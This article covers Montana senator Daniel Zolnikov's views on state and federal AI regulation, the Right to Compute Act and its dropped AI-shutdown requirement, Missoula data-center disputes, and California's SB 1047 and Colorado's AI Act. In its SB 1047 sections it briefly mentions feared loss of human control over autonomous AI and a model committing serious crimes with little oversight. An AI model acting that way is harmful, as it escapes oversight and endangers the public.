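# Daniel Zolnikov on State and Federal Regulation of AI

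## Who Zolnikov is and what he thinks states should do

Daniel Zolnikov (born 1987) is a Republican state senator from Billings, Montana, who has sponsored much of his state's law on digital technology. His best-known bill is the Right to Compute Act of 2025, the first state law to limit a government's power to restrict computing, including AI. His work bears on a wider dispute over whether each state should write its own rules for AI or Congress should write one set for the whole country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that by September 2025 this once abstract question had become central to practical policymaking. Zolnikov has given his views on it mostly in interviews during the Montana legislative session of early 2025 and just after it.

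### From privacy bills to AI

Zolnikov entered the Montana House in January 2013 and immediately began working on privacy. Murphy (2025), writing for the UM Legislative News Service at the University of Montana, reports that the new legislator had a "black helicopter award" on his desk, which mocked privacy proposals that some people likened to conspiracy theories. A few months later, Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which made the proposals seem less eccentric. When Yamanaka (2017) interviewed him for public radio in *Capitol Connections* in March 2017, Zolnikov was in his third term and chaired the House Energy and Technology Committee. He left the House in September 2020 for a job with an energy company and returned to the legislature as a senator in January 2023.

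That year he sponsored a consumer data privacy law that passed unanimously, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 19 May 2023. It covered companies handling the data of at least 50,000 Montana consumers. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, Zolnikov's 2025 bill amending the law halved that threshold to 25,000, added protections for minors and let the attorney general seek fines of up to $7,500 per violation. It also removed the 60-day period for fixing violations.

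His other notable law of 2023, Senate Bill 178, protects cryptocurrency mining, in which people run computers that process transactions in exchange for digital coins. It lets miners work "without being subjected to undue discrimination or requirements", as quoted in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) by MultiState, a government affairs firm. MultiState calls it the country's first right-to-mine law, while Pluribus News calls it one of the first, along with one in Arkansas.

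In January 2025 he introduced Senate Bill 163, which adds neural data to a genetic privacy act he had sponsored two years earlier. Neural data means brain activity that an electronic device measures, processes and records. Companies must get a person's express consent before they collect, use or disclose it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the House passed it too. Few Montanans own a device that records brain activity, but he wanted to legislate before advertisers took an interest. Gianforte vetoed Zolnikov's genomic security bill from the same session, Senate Bill 410, and Zolnikov's student privacy bill failed, according to Legilist.

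Zolnikov calls himself a "liberty-minded Republican" and sits on the board of the Frontier Institute, the free-market think tank in Montana where the right-to-compute bill originated. He also has a long list of privacy regulations to his name, and a theory of how they fit with his free-market views.

### Data as land

He explained his view in June 2025 to Ethan Charles Holmes, who wrote the article *Montana* in American Thinker. Zolnikov starts from private property. His neighbors may build and invent what they like on their own land, but not on his. He wants the same rule for personal data: "you don't get to innovate with my data without my consent". Otherwise, he thinks companies should be free to innovate. The rule has worked for land for hundreds of years, he said, and his bills apply it to technology.

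If one accepts the analogy, his record no longer seems contradictory. A privacy law marks a boundary, as even a very small government does for landowners, and leaves the company alone on its own side. The same respect for ownership means that people may use their own computers as they please. It also helps explain why he told Sagner (2025), in *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that spring that "the foundation of good AI legislation is privacy legislation." On this view, a state with a good privacy law has already done much of its work on AI.

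His neural data bill fits the analogy well because it requires a company to ask first. The fit is weaker in his general privacy law, which lets a company sell ordinary consumer data to brokers until the consumer opts out.

Some harms involve no misuse of personal data. An insurer's algorithm could wrongly refuse to pay for a treatment while using only records that the patient agreed to share. Zolnikov seems to accept that the state may intervene in such cases. Kiowa County Press' *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, a reprint of a Daily Montanan story from about 1 March 2025, lists him as a co-sponsor of three bills by Jill Cohenour, a Democratic representative. One, which a committee tabled, would have regulated the use of AI in health insurance decisions. The others dealt with people's rights in their name and likeness and with fabricated explicit images.

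Besides property, Zolnikov has a second rule: states should allow a technology first, then add limits for particular abuses. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he told the Daily Montanan. How much regulation this allows depends on how many abuses legislators find.

Zolnikov told Holmes that technology companies with a huge say over people's lives were also impeding freedom, though in a different way from government. In an undated radio interview with 930 KMPT, he objected to companies passing the financial risk of data centers on to ordinary ratepayers. A utility might, he said, build a power plant that takes 15 years to pay off for a customer with a five-year plan. He wanted the utility and the data center to carry that risk, or the data center to build its own power supply.

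### How states and Congress share power

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. The most important of these powers for technology is regulating commerce between states, because almost any software crosses state lines. States may legislate on the same subjects for their own residents, but where a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause. This is called *preemption*. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption from a conflict between the two laws. A president cannot preempt state law alone, as Butler (2025) stressed in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department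 task force to challenge those laws in court, The Next Web (2026) reported, on grounds that include an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. That argument can succeed even where Congress has passed no law, because courts read Congress's commerce power as implying a limit on the states, known as the "dormant Commerce Clause". *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained*, in which a lawyer writes for the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, describes this limit.

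According to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), Congress and Trump had tried four times in just over a year to preempt state AI laws. As of June 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and states had gone ahead with their own. Supporters of preemption call the result a *patchwork* of differing state laws, all of which bind a company that sells nationwide. Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Opponents of preemption see the states as "laboratories of democracy", where one state tries a policy and the others learn from it without running the risk. The image goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues (2025), a group of Republican governors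 that included Montana's, used the phrase when they asked Congress to leave state AI powers alone.

### Fifty experiments, many of them bad

Zolnikov also describes the states as laboratories. He told Holmes that states used to let Washington handle most digital policy, and that they began to act for themselves once they saw it falling behind, whether it was unable to keep pace or unwilling. "The benefit is you have 50 experiments, the lab of democracy," he said. But he thought many of the new laws, especially on AI, come from people who do not understand the technologies, hear only the negatives and miss the benefits.

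In the first half of that, Zolnikov argues that states should act because Congress has not. This is weaker than claiming that states have a right to govern technology whatever Congress does. A legislator would need the stronger claim to oppose a competent federal law on principle. Zolnikov may well believe it too, but he did not say so to Holmes.

Zolnikov wants states to be free to legislate, but he also wants them to restrict technology less. In Montana he can have both, because he persuaded the legislature to take his approach. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires restrictions on computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". The statute binds government only in Montana, and he considers many other states' laws foolish. "Most states are going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering," he said in a remark that MultiState reprinted in April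 2025. He told Pluribus News that spring that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that he wanted people to notice Montana going the opposite way.

Someone who sees states as laboratories can reply that failed experiments are part of the method, because other states see a bad law drive business away and decline to copy it. But this works only if the law's effects stay mostly within the state that passed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued in a June letter to Senate leaders that they do not, because companies want one national product and build it to comply with the rules of the states that regulate. People in a state that chose not to regulate then get the limited version anyway. If the Chamber is right, Montana cannot fully run its own permissive experiment while larger states run restrictive ones. Zolnikov has not addressed this argument in his published interviews,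 and it is probably the hardest one for someone with his two commitments to answer.

Preemption would be an awkward solution for Zolnikov, since a broad federal ban on state AI rules could override his own laws. In June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, listed Montana among 17 states with privacy laws that let people deny AI their personal data, and warned that Congress was threatening such protections, Broadband Breakfast reported. That same month, Zolnikov called the standoff with Congress "kind of a Catch-22", according to AI News' *Big Beautiful Bill Would Block State AI Regulation for 10 Years*.

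Zolnikov told the Daily Montanan that other states were "basically trying to ban everything", a claim that is hard to reconcile with their bills. Murphy notes that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 450 AI bills in 2024 and sorted them into three main types, covering government use of AI, deepfakes and consumer protection. The new laws that MultiState listed in the week it covered Montana's Act were mostly about sexual deepfakes, government AI policies and study committees. Montana passed similar measures in 2025. Zolnikov has a better case against the broad bills on automated decisions, which were fewer and mostly failing that year.

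### Bans and a short calendar

Zolnikov told Murphy in February 2025 that he recognized the new technology's power but that legislation should not try to ban it, as he had seen other states do. "That's not how an innovative nation works," he said. In committee, he blamed fear of the unknown and said Americans used to find innovation exciting.

Zolnikov resists bans on what private people do with lawful tools, but he has sponsored bans aimed at foreign adversaries and state-issued money. The genomic security bill that Gianforte vetoed would have barred Montana's medical and research facilities from using gene-sequencing software from hostile nations such as China. Another of his 2025 bills prohibited the use of a central bank digital currency, which is money that a government's central bank issues electronically.

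Montana's calendar also shapes how he legislates. The legislature meets for 90 days every other year, a schedule Murphy says only three other states share. "You only have one shot to do it and do it right," Zolnikov told her publication, adding that failure was not really an option. A legislature that must wait two years to revisit a subject has reason to prefer broad principles to detailed rules about today's products. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Murphy that technology laws go out of date when they are specific. The legislature did revisit Zolnikov's privacy law in 2025 and made it stricter.

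Zolnikov thinks being a small state has advantages. He says Montana's 2023 privacy law was able to break through a "firewall" of Republican states passing diluted acts because the "big power brokers" have nobody on the ground in Helena. This is his best practical argument for state lawmaking, because it suggests why a small legislature might pass something that a heavily lobbied Congress would not, though it relies on his own account of his own bill.

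### Later remarks

The legislature had no regular session in 2026, and there are few statements from Zolnikov from around then. A forum thread titled *Right to compute laws may be coming to your state this year* quotes him from an article in the online publication VKTR. *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* (ohjeez, 2026) had shared the article by 1 February 2026. He summed up Montana's Act as "Everything is legal except for what's not", with exceptions to come for things like deepfakes. He also said that "other jurisdictions" could not limit AI or computation except for safety or security. A Montana statute cannot bind other states, so he presumably meant cities and counties. If so, he supports experiments by states but not by local governments, and accepts the state overruling local governments much as Congress might overrule the state.

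The KMPT interview may be from the same period. The host posted a summary generated by the transcription program Otter.AI. In it, Zolnikov criticizes overly stringent state AI laws, compares them to outdated rules for early cars, and asks for flexible standards. The summary is consistent with his quoted remarks elsewhere, but its wording is machine-generated.

On 16 June 2026, state legislators from across the country wrote to Congress to oppose the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have preempted certain state AI laws for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped organize the letter. Of Montana's 150 legislators, only Shane Klakken, Jacinda Morigeau and Peter Strand signed it, so the lack of Zolnikov's signature is poor evidence that he favored the bill.

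## Montana's Right to Compute Act

Zolnikov introduced the Right to Compute Act as Senate Bill 212 on 24 January 2025. Governor Gianforte signed it on 16 April, and it took effect immediately. According to *Senate Bill 212* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025), a page of the Montana Free Press bill tracker, the Senate passed the bill 50–0, with all 18 Democrats in favor, and all eight Democrats on the House Business and Labor Committee also supported it. But on the House floor a week later, only three Democrats voted for it and 38 voted against. The bill still passed because every Republican who voted supported it.

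The Frontier Institute, on whose board Zolnikov sits, "had a hand in the drafting" of the Act, according to *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* (Boeh, 2025), an article for Palmetto Promise, a friendly policy group in South Carolina. The institute's founder, Kendall Cotton, was still promoting the Act a year later in *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?* (Frazier and Cotton, 2026), which discusses why other states might want to follow Montana.

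### The right and the test

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) starts from the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution. Legislators found that these clauses "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computers. The reliance on property rights fits Zolnikov's habit of treating data like land, and the Act is now in the chapter of the Montana Code Annotated on state agency actions that affect private property.

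Under Section 3, any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Lawyers call this test *strict scrutiny*, and courts mostly keep it for rights such as free speech. They normally uphold a business regulation if legislators could have had a sensible reason for it. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to prove that its restriction meets the test, which MultiState describes as very difficult. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likes this reversal of the burden of proof. He said, in a remark that Boeh quotes, that innovators become "innocent until proven guilty".

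The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public", which the government could not achieve by less restrictive means. So a county could have an excellent reason for a rule and still lose because a milder rule would have worked. Four interests qualify by name:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
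- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common law nuisances from physical data centers, such as noise or fumes that spoil a neighbor's use of land

The list is open-ended, so a government can argue for other interests. The final text makes this easier by dropping a limit in Zolnikov's original, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which recognized only interests in "public health or safety". Privacy is still not on the list, which is awkward for Zolnikov because his own privacy laws regulate how companies process data. A company could argue that these laws restrict its use of computers and must pass strict scrutiny. He would presumably reply that nobody has a right to compute with someone else's property.

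The act defines "computational resources" to include any tool, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that helps to process, store, send or use information. Read literally, that covers a data center, a phone, a spreadsheet and a filing cabinet. A public school that bans phones in class therefore restricts the owners' use of a computational resource. Courts would probably uphold the ban, but they would find little support for doing so in the text.

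The phrase "for lawful purposes" might narrow the Act. It leaves computer fraud illegal, but it is less clear whether the Act still protects a use of computers once a new law bans it. If it doesn't, legislators could avoid the Act's test simply by banning things, and courts will probably avoid a reading that makes the Act pointless.

The other phrase describes a covered restriction as one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The grammar allows two readings. The phrase may only repeat the finding that restrictions on computing infringe those rights, or it may require a challenger to prove an infringement first, in which case a lot of ordinary regulation would never face strict scrutiny.

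### The missing shutdown requirement

The preamble mentions that technology industry leaders worry that some uses of powerful computing pose a high risk to public health and safety. To address this risk in critical infrastructure, Zolnikov's original bill required anyone who used AI to control such a facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review the plan each year.

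A Senate committee amended the bill on 25 February. The Montana Legislature's second version of *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) replaces the earlier requirements with a much lighter duty, which became law. Whoever deploys the AI must write a reasonable risk management policy, but may do so after the system is running. The policy must consider guidance from a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but need not follow it. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act doesn't require anyone to file or test the policy, and it names no enforcing agency or penalty.

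The duty may also apply to very few systems. MultiState counts 22 categories of critical infrastructure in the older statute that the Act relies on, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. But the duty applies only if the AI also makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Act does not define that term. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses it for decisions such as whether a person gets a job or loan. An AI that opens a dam's gates makes no such decision, so under Colorado's meaning the duty would not cover the systems it seems designed for. A Montana court could use the ordinary meaning instead. Even under that reading, the Act exempts AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, common software such as firewalls, and chatbots with a use policy that forbids unlawful content.

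Many descriptions of the Act still include the shutdown requirement, which was in a draft but not in the final law. The short title in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) and in the Free Press tracker still ends with "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, written for westernmt.news just after the signing, lists a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews, as did Boeh four months later. The Act therefore does not show that a permissive AI law can include an off switch.

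The committee made the same swap in the list of compelling interests. Under the original list, a city that wanted a manual override at a privately run, AI-controlled water plant could have pointed to an interest the legislature had already approved. Now the city would have to persuade a court that the interest qualifies.

### Which governments the Act binds

Legislators object in the preamble that "federal and state governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on computing, but the rules that follow bind only Montana, its counties, cities and towns, and their agencies. Section 6 adds that nothing in the Act preempts federal law. The section has no practical effect, because a state statute cannot preempt federal law, but it does show that the bill was not an attempt to defy the federal government. Any federal plan also takes precedence over the Act's duty on critical infrastructure.

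Another line of the preamble calls the legislature "the proper branch of government" to set policy on computing under the state constitution. This line addresses who decides within Montana. It doesn't address whether Congress or the states should write AI rules, so the Act is poor evidence of Zolnikov's view on that question. Montanans could not use the Act against a federal restriction on AI. Zolnikov was referring to Montana's government when he said after the signing, as quoted by westernmt.news, that "Montana is doing the opposite by protecting freedom and restraining the government".

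The 2025 Act's general test affects local governments most, and a county may learn only in court whether its rule passes. Zolnikov's 2023 law on cryptocurrency mining limits local governments more precisely. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), they may not impose requirements on miners that data centers in the same area don't face, or keep miners out of industrial zones. A county attorney can read that law and know what the county may not do.

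### A county permit, step by step

Suppose a county requires a permit for any private computing cluster that draws more than one megawatt, and the owner of a two-megawatt cluster sues.

The Act clearly covers the county, the permit and the cluster. If the court also accepts that the permit infringes the owner's property rights, the county must show why it needs the permit. If it fears what customers might do with powerful AI, it may well have an interest of the highest order. But those customers can rent computing elsewhere, so the county would struggle to show that a permit in one county makes anyone safer.

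Noise is a better argument for the permit, because nuisance is on the list and the Act allows governments to prevent a nuisance as well as stop an existing one. But the permit would probably still fail because its threshold is based on electricity use, so a quiet two-megawatt cluster needs a permit while a loud half-megawatt cluster does not. A decibel limit at the property line would probably survive, since it would protect the neighbors and leave quiet clusters alone.

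Restrictions based on water and electricity use are harder to justify. A large cluster can strain the supply of both, but it's not obvious that buying a lot of power is a common law nuisance, so the county might have to persuade the court to recognize a new interest. In practice these are the main concerns. In July 2026 Missoula County's commissioners imposed a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centers. According to *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026), the planning director, Karen Hughes, told them that the main issue was energy and water consumption. She said backup generation for a 37-megawatt data center would be equivalent to all of Missoula's households. The county's resolution also listed noise, vibration, heat and air quality.

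A complete halt is a broad restriction, and the test requires narrow tailoring. But the halt is temporary, and planners are using the time to write more specific rules, which both help the county's case.

### Local critics and a lawsuit in Missoula

Some local officials complain that they can't tell what the Act allows. In Yellowstone County, Quantica Infrastructure's plan for a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview prompted a petition, with more than 7,000 signatures, to require two-thirds of county voters to approve such projects. "We don't know what we have the power to do," county commission chair Mark Morse said in an interview for *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026).

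Vanderby writes that the Act had effectively prevented the commissioners from acting. This is probably too strong for the data center petition, because the county's lawyers had an objection to the petition that would have applied even without Zolnikov's bill. Drew reports that in July the deputy county attorney, Steve Williams, cited *Treasure County v. Edlund*, in which the Montana Supreme Court ruled a citizens' initiative on wind farms unconstitutional. Williams thought the ruling would likely bar the petition too.

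A court may soon clarify what the Act means for zoning. In October 2026, Missoula's city council adopted an ordinance to keep data centers from expanding. Weiss's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026) reports that city staff said the ordinance closed a "loophole". The old rules allowed data centers that took up less than half of a facility. CubCloud AI, a local company, complied because its computers filled about 20 percent of its space (MATR, *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules*, 2026). The new definition of a data center depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of floor area.

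CubCloud sued the city on 4 November. According to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026), the company argues that the city has no compelling interest in stopping it from expanding and that the ordinance is not narrowly tailored. The Goldwater Institute, from Arizona, represents CubCloud through the Big Sky Legal Project, whose page is on the Frontier Institute's website. The Frontier Institute, which helped to draft the Act, therefore seems to have a part in enforcing it too.

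Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said that the city targeted data centers as "the wrong type of business". He argues that an ordinance that covers CubCloud can't be narrowly tailored to problems like noise, light and pollution. This partly answers the local critics, since it implies that a city could still regulate those problems directly. His argument is strong if CubCloud really does cause little disturbance, and much the same argument would defeat the one-megawatt permit.

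The city attorney, Ryan Sudbury, has said that the city will defend the ordinance. His best argument might rest on the phrase about infringing fundamental rights. Cities have long regulated land use, and courts have mostly accepted this as compatible with property rights. The ordinance might avoid strict scrutiny if CubCloud must first prove an infringement. Otherwise, every restriction on data centers in a Montana zoning code needs a compelling justification.

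As of 10 November, the city had not responded to the lawsuit, and other local politicians were still pursuing data center regulation despite it. MATR reports that Kristen Jordan, a city council member, was preparing a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones. Fairbanks (2026) reports in *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* that, the same week, Missoula County's commissioners unanimously accepted a study of data centers' impacts and told staff to draft new zoning rules.

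### What a later legislature can undo

The Act constrains counties, cities and agencies, which have to obey state statutes, much more than it constrains the legislature. Its test applies to any "law" the state enacts, but one legislature can't bind the next, so legislators who want a strict AI law in 2027 can repeal the Act, amend it or exempt the new law from it. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 has the same limit. It applies strict scrutiny to federal burdens on religion, but later Congresses can exempt new laws from it. Montana's legislators have restricted software before. They banned TikTok in 2023, which one reader raised as an objection in a comment under the westernmt.news report.

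The constitutional findings look like an attempt to get around this problem. If Montana's constitution already protects computing, no ordinary law can take the right away. But courts decide what the constitution protects, and they can treat the legislature's findings as persuasive or disregard them. A constitutional amendment, which legislators in New Hampshire have proposed, would be more secure.

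For now, the right depends on continued support in the legislature, whose next session begins in January 2027. The Northern Plains Resource Council's *Press Pause on Data Centers* calls for a two-year statewide pause on data centers and says local control policies "have been weakened", though it doesn't mention the Act. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, seems to expect the legislature to side with developers. He told residents in July that they would probably have to keep organizing, because the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done."

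## California's SB 1047 and Colorado's AI Act beside the Montana law

In his published interviews, Zolnikov criticizes other states' AI laws without naming California's SB 1047 or Colorado's AI Act. When his Act passed in April 2025, its promoters contrasted Montana with California and Virginia, whose governors had vetoed broad AI bills. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, drew the comparison with Colorado. Writing for the State Policy Network, which connects free-market think tanks, they describe both SB 1047 and the Colorado Act as infringements of the right to compute.

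### SB 1047 and the costliest models

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed SB 1047 at the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

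SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

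Before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a developer that published a model would not need a way to shut down other people's copies. Before release, the developer would have to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

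When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the company running the large computing cluster also had to record the customer's identity and payment method, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the computing the customer was using.

If a violation injured someone, harmed property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

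Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with current and former employees of those companies warning of risks from misinformation to losing control of autonomous AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction". If they are right about these risks, a voluntary promise is a weak safeguard, because a company can drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

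Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he did not think California should leave the subject to Washington, and said a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. Zolnikov's reason for state lawmaking is similar.

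Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability, annual outside audits or checks on cloud customers, and it does not forbid developers to release models they consider risky. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

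### Colorado's AI Act and ordinary decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) focused on how AI is used, and much less on the size of a model. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident in education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The harm it addressed was "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

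Suppose a company with 200 employees buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer must use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. It must also give the employer documents describing the training data, the software's known limits and the bias testing. The employer, as the "deployer", has its own duty of reasonable care. It must run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year, plus another within 90 days of any substantial modification. It must tell applicants about the software before deciding. If it rejects an applicant, it must give the main reasons and allow the applicant to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

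Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. If a company had followed the rules, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted the presumption. A company that claimed an exemption, or claimed to have found and fixed a violation itself, would have to prove its claim.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill in May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that five other leading Colorado Democrats with similar concerns pressed the legislature to delay the law. One was Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce it. Legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

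The AI company xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Later that month, a magistrate judge granted a joint motion to stay enforcement, HR Dive (2026) reported. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement law.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies still have to tell people when automated technology will materially influence a consequential decision. After a bad outcome, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and can also ask for human review, but the latter only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, the attorney general generally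 has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). Legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

As of early December 2026, Colorado is enforcing neither version of its AI law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit, which was still going in October, delays it (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which favors state protections, noted that the new version may make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removes many of the provisions at issue (EPIC, 2026, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

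Weiser's department published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

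Colorado narrowed its own law without an act of Congress, which may encourage people who see states as laboratories. But other states learned very little from the experiment. Colorado never enforced the 2024 Act, so nobody knows whether impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost.

### The wording Montana shares with Colorado

Colorado's AI Act called an AI system "high-risk" if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". Montana's law calls a system "critical" if it is designed and deployed to do the same. Both laws exempt narrow procedural tasks and a list of common software that includes calculators, spell-checkers and robocall filters. They also refer companies to the same outside frameworks, although Montana's enrolled bill misprints the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as "4200".

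So much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Zolnikov's drafters may not have copied Colorado directly. Montana's law also exempts AI that improves the result of a finished human activity or does preparatory work for an assessment. Both exemptions appear in the European Union's AI Act but not in Colorado's 2024 Act. The drafters may have worked from a later bill that combined provisions from both acts.

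Montana's definition is looser than Colorado's. Colorado exempted common software unless it made consequential decisions or was a substantial factor in them. Montana left out that condition and the list of decisions that count as consequential. Colorado also attached a duty of care, assessments and notices to its definition, while Montana required only one written policy, and only for critical infrastructure.

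### Who has to justify what

The three laws place the burden of justification on different people.

| | Montana's Act (2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Colorado's Act (2024, since replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | State and local restrictions on computing | Training and release of the costliest models, and large computing clusters | AI that helps to decide about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters |
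| Who must justify what, and to whom | A government must show a court that its restriction is necessary and narrow | A developer must show an auditor and the attorney general that it took reasonable care | Developers and deployers must document their care for the attorney general, and deployers must explain adverse decisions to consumers |
| Harms it addresses | Needless limits on property and expression | Mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more | Unlawful discrimination |

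The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, writes that New Hampshire's version of the Montana law "flips the burden of proof" from citizens to the government. This is true of the burden of justifying a law, but in California and Colorado the attorney general would already have mostly carried the burden of proving that a company broke the law.

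Barkley and Chinault argue that states should punish harmful conduct and leave computing itself alone. They say that SB 1047 would have set a "permission slip" precedent, and they imagine a family that needs special approval for a powerful home server. The bill's text does not support the "permission slip" claim very well. Developers would not have needed a license. They would have judged for themselves whether a release was too risky, and sent their first compliance statement to the attorney general up to 30 days after it. The bill also would not have applied to the family unless it had spent $100 million on training.

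Barkley and Chinault accept that the thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but they worry mainly that later laws would lower them. That's a reasonable worry about legislatures in general, though SB 1047 offered some protection against it. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts and let them rise only with inflation, so regulators could not have extended the bill's rules to a home server without a new law.

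They complain that Colorado's Act swept in small businesses, which is partly right. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could avoid the risk program, the impact assessments and the public website statement if it met certain conditions, such as not training the system on its own data. It still had to use reasonable care, notify people and handle their appeals.

### The same rules under Montana's test

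Montana's legislature could pass a copy of either law and exempt it from the Right to Compute Act. If it passed one without an exemption, a court might apply strict scrutiny.

California would easily show that SB 1047 serves a compelling interest, since few government interests are stronger than preventing mass casualties. The dispute would be over whether the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. The cost threshold helps the state because it exempts almost everyone. But a challenger could adapt Newsom's objection and argue that if a cheap specialized model can be just as dangerous, the law misses part of the danger it is meant to prevent. The challenger would add that California later settled for the less restrictive SB 53.

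The state could reply that publishing a safety framework does not stop a dangerous release. I think the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm would be the most likely to survive in court, because it applies only when that risk exists.

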